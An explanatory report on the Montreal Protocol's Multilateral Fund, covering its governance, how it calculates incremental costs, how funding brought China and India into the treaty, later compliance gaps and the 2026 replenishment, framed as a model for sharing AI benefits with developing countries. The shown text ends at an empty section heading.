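# The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund as a Model for Sharing AI Benefits with Developing Countries

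## What is the Multilateral Fund, and how does it decide what to pay?

The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol (the Fund) pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer or warm the climate. People who design international agreements on AI study it as a working example of a treaty that pays countries to comply. An AI agreement may also need countries that did little to create the danger and would give something up by accepting the rules.

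### The treaty and its two timetables

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, aerosols and solvents, break apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to cut the production and consumption of CFCs and of halons, a related family of chemicals used in fire-fighting. Later amendments added other groups, including HCFCs, which industry had adopted as replacements for CFCs. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which do not harm ozone but trap heat. The treaty's term for all the chemicals it lists is "controlled substances". It sets limits for whole countries and defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

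Developing countries whose use of CFCs and halons was below a set level get later deadlines. Under *Article 5*, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, a developing country qualifies if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year when the Protocol took effect for it, or at any time until 1 January 1999. Countries that qualify are called Article 5 countries. Because the limit is per person, a country of one billion people could consume almost 300,000 tonnes a year and still qualify. The article has no income test, so a country does not lose its status by growing richer. According to the Multilateral Fund, China sat on the developing-country side of the Fund's governing committee in 2025.

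Industrialised countries had to end their consumption of CFCs by 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. Article 5 countries had until 2010, but had to freeze consumption in July 1999 at their average for 1995 to 1997, halve it by 2005 and cut it by 85 per cent by 2007. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) sets out similar step-by-step schedules for the newer substances. Article 5 countries must cut HCFCs by 97.5 per cent by 2030. Most of them froze HFCs in 2024 and must cut them by 80 per cent by 2045, while India, Pakistan, Iran and seven Gulf and neighbouring states start four years later and must cut them by 85 per cent by 2047.

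In 1987 developing countries got little beyond the delay. The Ozone Secretariat's 1987 text of *Article 5* adds only a commitment to "facilitate" subsidies, aid, credits and access to technology, without specifying a sum or creating an institution to provide them. The parties changed this at their London meeting in 1990 by writing a new Article 10, after hard bargaining with China and India.

Article 10 of the Protocol creates the Fund and obliges the donor countries, meaning the industrialised parties outside Article 5, to finance it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the financial mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of bringing Article 5 countries into compliance. "Agreed" means that donors owe only what a committee accepts as the extra cost of compliance, rather than everything a country spends on it. Donors must pay this on top of their other aid. They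 divide the bill by the United Nations scale of assessments, the formula member states use to share the UN's own budget, and no single donor's share may exceed 22 per cent.

Under Article 5, developing countries' compliance in turn "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". If a government has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because money or technology has not arrived, it may notify the secretariat. The parties must then take up the matter at their next meeting, and until they decide, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country. The clause does not automatically release the country from its deadlines, but donors who fail to pay weaken their own case for demanding that developing countries comply.

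### Who controls the money

The treaty's parties set the Fund's overall policies and budget, and an Executive Committee of fourteen countries runs it between the parties' meetings. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* give seven seats to donor countries and seven to Article 5 countries. Each group chooses its own members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year.

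The Committee must first seek consensus. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the donors and a majority of the Article 5 countries. When all fourteen members vote, seven from each group, a proposal needs ten votes, with at least four from each group. Any four members of either group can therefore block a proposal that the other ten support. The voting rule seems to have influenced decisions without being used. *Funding for Good* (Birmpili, 2023), a presentation on how the Fund works, reported that the Committee had always decided by consensus.

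In most international finance, those who pay more get more say. At the World Bank, votes largely follow shareholdings. A formal vote in the council of the Global Environment Facility, a fund that serves several environmental treaties, needs the support of both 60 per cent of the participating countries and countries that account for 60 per cent of the contributions. If the Montreal parties had weighted votes purely by contribution, Article 5 countries would have had almost none. The Protocol's own rule for tightening the controls once favoured the heaviest users. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records that the 1987 text required a two-thirds vote by parties representing at least half of total consumption. The London amendment replaced the consumption requirement with a majority of each group.

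The two sides have equal votes on how the Fund spends its money, so a majority of Article 5 members can block a bad spending rule. But the money comes from national treasuries, and those members cannot make another country's parliament pay. The Fund's terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*, forbid the Committee to commit money before contributions arrive. A donor may also deliver up to 20 per cent of its contribution through its own projects in countries it selects, provided the projects meet the treaty's criteria.

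A small secretariat in Montreal prepares the Committee's papers and examines every request. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) acts as treasurer. Four agencies carry out most of the projects: UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank. Each government chooses an agency to submit and defend its project because, as Birmpili explained, countries cannot intervene in the Committee on their own projects.

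Because the Fund serves one treaty, the parties can change its instructions directly. The Global Environment Facility, by contrast, takes guidance from six conventions, and its council turns that guidance into funding rules. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Dedicated Multilateral Fund*, a briefing for negotiators of a plastics treaty, gives this as a reason to prefer a dedicated fund, since each extra step between a treaty and its funding raises the risk that the funding stops matching the treaty's goals.

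### From country programme to final payment

A country must in principle prepare a national plan, called a "country programme", before it can receive investment money, according to *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, Kelly's (2004) evaluation for the World Bank. With an agency's help, the government surveys who makes and uses controlled substances, compares replacement technologies and phase-out schedules, and submits an action plan with the laws it intends to pass. The early programmes were often weak. Reviews in 1993 and 1995 found that many governments felt little ownership of plans that agencies had helped to write, and the 1995 review linked this to delays in approving and carrying out projects.

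The Fund measures progress using the production and consumption each country reports every year and a national starting point agreed between the government and the Committee. Each approved project reduces the amount still eligible for funding. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel notes that once a plan covers all of a country's remaining HCFC consumption, nothing further is eligible, and a later change to the agreement may alter the targets without adding money.

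The core of the calculation is the incremental cost. Birmpili defined it as the difference between the status quo and compliance with the Protocol. In simplified form:

*incremental cost = capital cost of conversion + extra operating costs for a limited period − savings*

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists the costs the Fund may cover. Capital costs include new or converted equipment, patents, designs and royalties, retraining, and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. A producer can also claim for plant that it has to retire early. The Fund covers operating costs, such as more expensive raw materials, only for a transition period. *Annex IV* also requires the cheapest effective option and says savings should be taken into account case by case, for example where a new production line uses less material than the old one.

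The Committee then deducts costs that it does not think the Fund should cover. It does not pay for the foreign-owned share of a factory. The Panel, which has to estimate needs for thousands of firms, deducts a flat 15 per cent from manufacturing costs to account for foreign ownership. The other main deduction is for exports. The Committee's guidelines reduce the grant to a factory that sells a substantial part of its output to donor countries. Both rules direct the money to conversions that benefit developing countries, rather than to multinationals and their customers, who can afford to pay for themselves.

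What remains must pass a test of value for money. Every proposal states its cost per kilogram of controlled substance eliminated, and the Committee has set a ceiling on this figure for each industrial sector. Kelly notes that the ceilings make similar projects cost the Fund the same whichever agency runs them. The method assumes that conversion leaves a firm no better and no worse off, but a firm whose conversion costs more than the ceiling must pay the difference itself. Judging projects by cost per kilogram also favours large factories, where one new production line eliminates a lot of CFC. According to Kelly, the Fund spent its first decade on large, easily identifiable users, and by 2004 it faced many small, scattered workshops for which it had made no early plan. The Panel's 2026 estimates include a scenario with higher ceilings for small and medium-sized firms.

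Under the rules in the 1993 handbook, project proposals must reach the secretariat at least six weeks before a meeting. Those above $500,000 go to the Committee for approval, while agencies can approve smaller ones within a work programme that the Committee has accepted. The money normally comes as a grant, although the rules allow a very cheap loan where an investment would pay for itself within a year or two.

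In its first years the Fund mostly paid factory by factory. A new strategy in 2001 moved it towards agreements covering a whole sector or country, with the money tied to national targets. These agreements run for several years, and the Fund pays the grant in instalments. For HCFC plans, a country must have paid out at least 20 per cent of the previous instalment before it requests the next, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and at least 10 per cent of the money for the refrigeration repair trade must be held back until the last instalment. Where an agreement requires it, an independent verifier must confirm the consumption figures before the Fund releases any money. Unspent balances go back to the Fund within twelve months of a project's completion.

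These agreements let the Committee reduce a country's funding by a set sum for every kilogram it consumes above its target. They follow a standard template, and the Multilateral Fund attached a revised version of it to its report to the Twenty-second Meeting of the Parties. The Committee can take the reduction from instalments it has not yet released, so it does not have to recover cash from a government.

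### An illustration: one refrigerator factory

Suppose a refrigerator factory in an Article 5 country uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year, some to blow insulating foam and some as coolant. Foreign investors own 30 per cent of it, and it exports nothing to donor countries. The factory and its costs are invented, but the funding ceiling of $13.76 per kilogram for household refrigeration comes from the Executive Committee's 1995 guidelines.

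| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs to eliminate | 100 tonnes a year | 100,000 kg |
| New equipment, licences and training | assumed | $1,400,000 |
| Extra operating costs in the transition period | assumed | + $300,000 |
| Savings on materials | assumed | − $100,000 |
| Incremental cost | sum of the three lines above | $1,600,000 |
| Cost per kilogram | $1,600,000 ÷ 100,000 kg | $16.00 |
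| Most the ceiling allows | 100,000 kg × $13.76 | $1,376,000 |
| Deduction for foreign ownership | 30% of $1,376,000 | − $412,800 |
| **Final grant** | $1,376,000 − $412,800 | **$963,200** |

The example applies the ceiling before the ownership deduction. The reverse order gives the same answer if the ceiling then covers only the locally owned 70 tonnes.

The factory's owners must pay the remaining $636,800. Of this, $480,000 is the foreign investors' 30 per cent of the full cost, and $156,800 is the local owners' share of the amount above the ceiling. The grant for "all agreed incremental costs" thus covers about 60 per cent of the cost of this conversion. If the project cost $1,200,000 instead, or $12 per kilogram, it would fall below the ceiling, the grant would be $840,000 and the local owners would pay nothing. A firm whose costs are below the ceiling has some reason to overstate them,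 because the Fund would cover most of the difference up to the ceiling. The main safeguard against this is the secretariat's line-by-line review.

If the grant were part of a national agreement with instalments of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, the payments would be $385,280, $385,280 and $192,640, with each one after the first released only after verification. If the agreement also set a penalty of $20 per kilogram and the country exceeded its target by five tonnes, the Committee could withhold $100,000, more than half of the last instalment. The Fund would also pay the agency's fee, which would be about $92,500 at 9.6 per cent, the average rate in the Panel's 2026 estimates.

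The Fund reimburses the cost of obeying a rule rather than distributing a share of profits, so no line in the table depends on how much money anyone makes. If a chemical company earned a fortune from CFC substitutes, it would owe Article 5 countries nothing under Article 10, and this factory's grant would still be $963,200. Some of the grant might go to such a company, because patents and royalties count as incremental costs. By the same logic, the Fund can pay the same factory twice. Firms that switched from CFCs to HFCs can apply again for conversion money now that the treaty limits HFCs, according to the Executive Committee's 2025 report, published by the Ozone Secretariat.

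By the same logic, the countries that use the most controlled substances receive the most money, regardless of how poor they are. Of the approvals that the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* divides by size of consumer, about $350 million was approved for countries with low consumption and $3.7 billion for larger consumers. A poor country with few refrigerators and no chemical industry can claim little because it has little to convert.

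## Did the money bring China and India into the treaty?

China and India both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Donor countries then agreed to create the Fund, and China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. The promise of money was probably necessary to bring them in, but the treaty also threatened their trade, and the order of events does not show how much each pressure mattered.

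### Why they stayed out

In the late 1980s industrialised countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but consumed 88 per cent of its CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). That is more than twenty times as much per person as in developing countries. China and India used little, but they were building the industry to use much more, and by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. In a column written before the London meeting, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows reported that India's CFC use was growing by 30 per cent a year, fast enough to double in under three years, and that China planned to supply 200 million households with refrigerators. A forecast of the time, cited in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000), put the two countries' share of world CFC consumption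 at a third by 2008.

This growth gave them bargaining power. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total worldwide emissions, so new factories in Asia could cancel out cuts in Europe and America. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept within the 1987 limits for developing countries. The industrialised countries therefore needed China and India to sign the treaty and accept tighter limits.

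A Chinese official acknowledged that ozone loss would hurt China more than any other country, since a fifth of the world's people lived there, but added that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that production would continue. India objected that the treaty was unfair, because other countries had caused the damage, and that it would be hard to carry out. About two-thirds of India's users of controlled substances were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to find or convert. Indian officials also feared depending on foreign companies for replacement chemicals, some of which would have to be phased out within a few decades. The 1987 treaty addressed these concerns with only a ten-year delay and a vague promise of help.

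Some observers thought the two countries were abusing their position. Meadows called their stance "environmental blackmail" and argued that nobody should reward it. The Indian government answered that those who had caused the problem should pay to solve it.

### The bargain in London

In March 1989, at a London conference on saving the ozone layer, China's environment commissioner proposed a global fund. Industrialised countries would pay for all of it and supply substitutes "free of charge". India mainly wanted the technology transferred outright, so that its own companies could make the substitutes. Many Western manufacturers resisted because they held the patents.

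Negotiators spent the following year on the details. A working group met in Geneva in February and March 1990 to design ways of financing developing countries' compliance, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Second Session of the Second Meeting* (1990). The Secretariat also reported that Brazil, China, Egypt and India were preparing studies of their own incremental costs and expected tentative results by the London meeting in June.

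The United States was the main obstacle. DeSombre attributes its opposition to fear that paying to protect the ozone layer would set a precedent, and that it might then have to pay far more for climate change. In May 1990 American negotiators refused to commit new money. The White House dropped its opposition in mid-June under pressure from allied governments, members of Congress and American chemical companies.

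According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the delegate of "a major potential contributor" accepted the programme on the condition that it created no new bureaucracy and left investment finance to the World Bank. The delegate added that the programme should not be treated as a precedent for other negotiations. The report does not name the country, but the conditions fit the American position, and the United States was to pay $40 million over three years, a quarter of the initial budget.

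China and India attended the parties' meeting of 27 to 29 June 1990 without having joined the treaty. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, reminded the delegates that two of the countries still outside it had over a third of the world's people. The parties set up an interim fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which they could raise by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties to the Protocol". The text names neither China nor India, but the parties applied it to both. In June 1991 Tolba (1991) told them that China's accession meant the budget had to rise to $200 million, and they agreed in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/22*. India's accession brought it to $240 million. Britain had made a similar offer of its own, pledging at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

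China and India got less on technology than they had asked for. Article 10A of the amended treaty (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990) requires each party to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions", but it does not require anyone to give technology away. According to Hansard (1990), the official parliamentary record, Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, explained that governments could not guarantee the transfer of technology that private companies owned. Negotiators addressed this gap through the clause in Article 5 that links developing countries' compliance to both technological and financial support.

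The United States got its disclaimer in paragraph 10 of Article 10, under which the financial mechanism is "without prejudice to any future arrangements" on other environmental issues. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, which set up the interim fund, uses the same wording. A new passage in the preamble also justified the payments on grounds specific to ozone: the sum needed was predictable, and the money could be expected to make a substantial difference to a scientifically established problem. These limits did not prevent imitation. DeSombre found that every major global environmental agreement negotiated in the following decade provided for developing countries' incremental costs. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 even made developing countries' obligations depend on whether the money arrived.

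After the parties adopted the amendment by consensus, India's delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate made a similar promise. Pfluger treats these statements as signatures and dates both countries' entry to June 1990, but China formally acceded a year later and India two years later.

### Money, trade measures or both

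A government weighing whether to join could compare two sides of an account:

*value of a healthier ozone layer + expected grants and technology + trade lost by staying out > cost of giving up controlled substances*

The London meeting raised the expected grants from almost nothing. It also raised the cost of staying out. The 1987 treaty had banned only developing-country members from exporting controlled substances to outsiders from 1993, and the amendment extended the ban to all members. In the same week the industrialised countries agreed to end their use of CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it, which reduced the future market for goods that contained them. The dates overlap closely:

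| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Members must ban imports of CFCs and halons from outsiders |
| 29 June 1990 | The parties agree to create the Fund and widen the export ban |
| 14 June 1991 | China accedes |
| 1 January 1992 | Deadline for listing products containing CFCs or halons, whose import from outsiders members must then ban |
| 19 June 1992 | India accedes |
| 1 January 1993 | Members must ban exports of CFCs and halons to outsiders |

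India joined about six months before the export ban began. That timing is consistent with a government responding to the trade measures, but also with one that had accepted the money and was slow to join.

DeSombre gives a reason to doubt that trade measures alone would have brought China and India into the treaty. A country that imports its CFCs loses its supply if it stays out, but China and India made their own. They could have formed a rival trading bloc, supplying each other and any other country outside the treaty. Of the developing countries that produced these chemicals, only Mexico signed at the start. China's accession probably made a rival bloc less viable for India, which had lost its largest possible partner.

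The differences between Chinese industries are more informative than the dates. Pfluger, drawing on research by Zhao and Ortolano, separates industries that exported a great deal, such as refrigeration, from those that sold mostly at home, such as foam. Exporters had a commercial reason to convert because they wanted to keep selling to countries that had joined the treaty. Foam makers had no foreign customers pressing them, so their motive came from the Fund's grants. On this account, trade pressure and grants reached different firms, and a treaty with only one of them would have left a large part of Chinese industry with little reason to convert.

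Cheaper substitutes explain less of why China and India joined. By 1988 several companies were selling competitively priced replacements for some uses, including electronics and food packaging, but DeSombre reports that many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. The ten-year delay had been available since 1987 without persuading either country to join. It may still have been necessary, since neither country was ever offered money without it.

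Some developing countries joined the treaty before the Fund existed. Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were early members, and Brazil acceded in March 1990, according to the ratification list in the treaty database LegaCarta (*Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*). Brazil joined during the negotiations over money, so it may have been counting on their success. Even so, these cases are evidence against the claim that developing countries in general join only when a fund already exists.

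Both scholars give the money the larger role. DeSombre calls the Fund the element that allowed universal participation. Pfluger judges that payments were the dominant factor for China and India but worked together with the threat of sanctions, and doubts that a treaty without both could repeat the result. Their evidence is historical, with two main cases and no comparison country that was offered money without trade measures. A delay, the original trade measures and a vague promise of aid had failed to bring in either country by June 1990, but the timing cannot show how much money would have been enough or whether money would have worked alone.

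India joined because it expected money, not because of grants it had already received. A treaty clause backed that expectation by giving India grounds to complain if the money didn't come. *The phase continues* (1995), a report in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, put the expected cost of India's phase-out at about $2 billion and its receipts by mid-1995 at just over $10 million.

### Did the paid countries comply?

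China and India had to do little at first after joining. Article 5 countries could increase their use of CFCs until July 1999, and DeSombre points out that they had good reason to do so, because CFCs were cheap, the Fund would help pay for conversion later, and higher consumption in 1995 to 1997 would raise the level at which their use was frozen. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The rules allowed this at the time, and the Executive Committee then restricted such funding. By 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons. DeSombre warned that growing capacity would let the large producers demand more money to stop.

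In March 1999 the Committee approved $150 million for China to end all its CFC production, and in November it approved $82 million for India to do the same. Both agreements set a production limit that fell each year up to 2010 and released the money in annual instalments after independent checks. China stopped production in July 2007, apart from a small amount for asthma inhalers, and India stopped in August 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline. This is the best evidence that payment secured compliance, because the money depended on measured results at known factories.

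The money did not stop CFC production at unknown factories. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was falling more slowly than expected. They calculated that global emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before, although countries were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheap.

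In a second *Nature* paper, published in 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China. They used frequent air measurements from two island stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where concentrations jump when the wind brings polluted air from the mainland. They then used computer models of the wind to estimate where the emissions came from and how large they must have been to produce these jumps. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and there were too few stations elsewhere to trace the rest.

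Air measurements detect emissions rather than production, and old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades. The team still judged new production the most likely explanation, because leakage from old stocks would not rise so sharply. The parties ordered a scientific and technical review, and the Chinese authorities inspected foam companies, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. In 2021 Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes below the 2014 to 2017 average.

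The evidence points to illegal producers outside the plants the Chinese government had been paid to close, so the episode does not show that the government took the Fund's money and broke its promise. It did, however, expose a weakness in paying for verified results. Inspectors visited the factories on their list and missed the breach, which scientists with no role in the Fund discovered from measurements of the air. Enforcement appears to have worked quickly once it began.

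A similar gap remains unexplained for HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFCs with a warming effect 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide (Yang, *Growing Apart*, 2023). Its main source is the production of HCFC-22. China and India, which made about three-quarters of the world's HCFC-22, both announced programmes to destroy the HFC-23. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated in *Nature Communications* that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Atmospheric measurements instead showed emissions at a record of nearly 16,000 tonnes in 2018. Either less HFC-23 was destroyed than reported, or somebody was making HCFC-22 without reporting it.

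The parties were still discussing the discrepancy when they met in Kigali in November 2026. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions data based on observations and asked the treaty's scientists for more analysis. In its account, the Secretariat named no country as responsible. The parties also failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions. These stations would make such emissions easier to trace.

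### China and India part ways

China and India had bargained together since the treaty's early years. From 2009 to 2013, they opposed a proposal to control HFCs, arguing that an ozone treaty had no authority over gases that only warm the climate. The alliance weakened when China accepted HFC controls under the Protocol after talks with the United States in June 2013. India held out until Narendra Modi's government took office in 2014. When the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, China and most other developing countries took the earlier of the two schedules for developing countries, while India and nine others took the later one.

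Yang explains the split mainly by who bought each industry's products. Chinese manufacturers of HFCs and cooling equipment depended on exports, so they began adapting to foreign rules soon after the first proposal in 2009, with their government's support. India's manufacturers sold mostly to a large and still unsaturated home market and had less to gain from moving early. Political systems widened the difference, because Beijing could go further than its industry wanted, while Delhi looked for a position that companies, campaigners and ministries could all accept. Yang observed negotiations and interviewed participants between 2017 and 2019, after the deal, so hindsight may have made some of the accounts too neat.

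The Fund supported countries on both Kigali schedules, so access to it cannot explain why China and India chose different ones. Exports had also helped persuade China to join the treaty in 1991, a year before India did. Negotiators who assumed that developing countries were a single bloc that would agree for the same amount of money would have misjudged both countries at Kigali, as well as the countries that followed each of them.

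## Has the money kept coming?

Donor countries have agreed a budget for the Fund every three years since 1991. In November 2026 they agreed $695 million for 2027 to 2029, the second-largest budget on record. Almost half of that is money left over from earlier years, and the budget contains less new money than any since the first.

### How the parties set a budget

The parties call each three-year budget a replenishment and start work on it a year ahead. At their November 2025 meeting, they agreed terms of reference for a study of needs in 2027 to 2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel then set up a task force of experts from donor and Article 5 countries, co-chaired by a Brazilian and an American. The parties had told the panel to use a method "informed by, but independent of" the Fund's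 business plan.

The task force lists what Article 5 countries must do from 2027 to 2029 to stay within the treaty's limits, and estimates the cost. The estimate covers instalments due under existing agreements, new national plans, verification, and the running costs of government ozone offices and the agencies. These years look expensive because two programmes overlap. Article 5 countries must almost completely phase out HCFCs by 2030. Most must also cut HFCs to 10 per cent below their starting level by January 2029, and India's group must freeze its HFCs by January 2028.

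The estimate is not binding. In July a working group of the parties questions the experts and can ask them to recalculate, and in November the parties negotiate the final figure. Most of the July discussion took place in a contact group, a smaller negotiating meeting with co-chairs from the Netherlands and the Maldives. The Bulletin names the countries that spoke in the open sessions but not those that spoke in the contact group. Outsiders can therefore see the opening positions and the final figure, but little of the negotiation in between.

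The donors then divide the new money by the UN scale of assessments. The United States pays the maximum share of 22 per cent, which leaves the others to cover 78 per cent:

*another donor's bill = 78% of the new money × its UN rate ÷ the combined UN rates of all donors except the United States*

The American share of the $360 million in new contributions for 2027 to 2029 is 22 percent, or $79.2 million, which is about $26 million a year. The same percentage of the new contributions in the previous budget was $115.6 million. Donors with low inflation may pay in their own currency at a fixed exchange rate, which is why the Ozone Secretariat's *Pre session documents* (2026) include a paper on inflation rates. Donors who do this know how much they will owe in their own currency, while the Fund bears the risk that the currency falls.

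### Must donors pay?

Under Article 10, the Fund "shall be financed by contributions" from the donor countries. This wording makes contributions mandatory, but the article does not fix an amount, and donors take part in deciding how much they pay.

The legal point came up again in July 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) says the European Union cited Article 10 as encouraging donor countries to contribute. That is weaker than the treaty's text, which uses "encouraged" only for contributions by the other parties, meaning the Article 5 countries. Either the Bulletin misreported the remark or the EU was hinting that richer developing countries should pay too.

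China is the obvious candidate to start contributing. Its rate on the UN scale for 2025 to 2027 is about 20 per cent, close to the American rate, but as an Article 5 country it owes the Fund nothing. When the US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it told the State Department to seek an end to China's developing-country status under the treaty. The United States proposed this at the parties' 2023 meeting in Nairobi, where delegates argued for about two hours before they could adopt the agenda. Reclassification would have given China earlier deadlines and ended its right to the Fund's money. China kept its status, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Meeting information* (2026) for the November 2026 meeting lists it among the Article 5 members selected for the Executive Committee.

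By a rough calculation, donors have paid at least about four-fifths of what they promised. They promised about $5.2 billion in new contributions from 1991 to 2026. By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The Committee may not commit money before it arrives, so the Fund must already have received that amount, and the four-fifths estimate allows for the part that came from interest. The true share is higher, because the Fund also holds unspent money and has paid for its own secretariat. These totals do not show which donors fell short.

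Arrears are a more visible problem in the treaty's trust fund, a much smaller account that pays for meetings and the Ozone Secretariat. In a note for the November meeting, the Secretariat assumed that only 70 to 80 per cent of contributions would arrive when it projected the account's balance. At the July talks, some delegates blamed the account's difficulties on parties that had not paid. All the treaty's parties contribute to the trust fund, so these figures do not measure how well donors pay the Multilateral Fund.

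### Thirteen budgets

The figures below are in millions of US dollars. They come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and, for the last row, from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat.

| Period | New contributions | Carried over | Interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240.0 | – | – | 240.0 |
| 1994–1996 | 455.0 | 55.0 | – | 510.0 |
| 1997–1999 | 466.0 | 74.0 | – | 540.0 |
| 2000–2002 | 440.0 | 35.7 | – | 475.7 |
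| 2003–2005 | 474.0 | 76.0 | 23.0 | 573.0 |
| 2006–2008 | 400.4 | 59.6 | 10.0 | 470.0 |
| 2009–2011 | 400.0 | 73.9 | 16.1 | 490.0 |
| 2012–2014 | 400.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 | 450.0 |
| 2015–2017 | 437.5 | 64.0 | 6.0 | 507.5 |
| 2018–2020 | 500.0 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 540.0 |
| 2021–2023 | 475.0 | 65.0 | – | 540.0 |
| 2024–2026 | 525.6 | 428.7 | 10.7 | 965.0 |
| 2027–2029 | 360.0 | 335.0 | – | 695.0 |

The initial $240 million includes the increases for China and India. For the next 33 years, new contributions stayed between $400 million and $526 million, even during the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Prices roughly doubled over that time, so the Fund's real income shrank.

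Funds carried over from earlier periods made up 44 per cent of the record budget for 2024 to 2026. The Bulletin attributes this mainly to the pandemic, but some of the money was older than that explanation suggests, because the parties had already decided to keep $246 million due in 2018 to 2020 for use after 2023. The Panel's definition of carry-over also includes contributions that the Fund still expects from the previous period, so carried-over funds have sometimes included money the Fund had not yet received.

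### The 2026 negotiation

In May 2026 the Panel estimated that Article 5 countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. Donors objected to the method at the working group's July meeting in Bangkok. Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted the Panel to use countries' actual consumption and to check how much of earlier budgets the Fund had spent. The Panel replied that its terms of reference required it to measure cuts from each country's baseline, the historical level from which the treaty counts reductions.

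The choice greatly affects the estimated cost. If a country with a baseline of 100 tonnes must come down to 90 but uses only 85, it already complies, yet an estimate calculated from the baseline still includes the cost of eliminating ten tonnes. Donors see that as paying for unnecessary cuts. Several parties in the contact group nonetheless opposed estimates based on the latest consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes fast-growing demand for air conditioning, which is one reason to share their caution, since a country at 85 tonnes today may later exceed 90.

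Japan identified another weak point, the Panel's assumption that all nineteen Article 5 countries that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment would do so. The Panel conceded that this was optimistic.

China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon argued that the budget should match the needs the Panel had identified. Other Article 5 countries thought the estimate left out digital tools for the repair trade and the recovery of old refrigerants. Small consumers complained that training technicians and running a licensing system cost much the same whether a country imports ten tonnes or a hundred. Cuba warned that it and similar countries already had too little money for the first stage of their HFC work, and asked the parties to have the Executive Committee consider this when it reviews its cost guidelines in 2028. The EU, Canada and the United States resisted, and the proposal lapsed.

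The working group asked the Panel for new calculations. The Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment* records a request for several versions of the cost per kilogram, including one based on historical figures and one on each country's past six years. The revised range was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a report from the Kigali talks. The recalculation had lowered the estimate by about 4 per cent.

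In Kigali, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, who was also president of the meeting, asked for an ambitious and predictable budget. "We start with resources, because everything else depends on them," she said. The talks ran past their Friday deadline into the early hours of Saturday, 7 November, and ended well below the Panel's range:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
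| Change in total budget | (695 − 965) ÷ 965 | −28% |
| Change in new contributions | (360 − 525.6) ÷ 525.6 | −32% |
| Budget against the lowest estimate | 695 ÷ 1,230 | 57% |
| Budget against the highest estimate | 695 ÷ 1,692 | 41% |
| Shortfall from the lowest estimate | 1,230 − 695 | $535 million |

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat described the package as "continued and adequate support" and said the package addressed the efficient use of unspent funds. The Secretariat works for the parties, so it was unlikely to call their decision inadequate. According to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, many delegates said the sum did not reflect real and growing needs.

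### Retreat, or a fund using up its savings?

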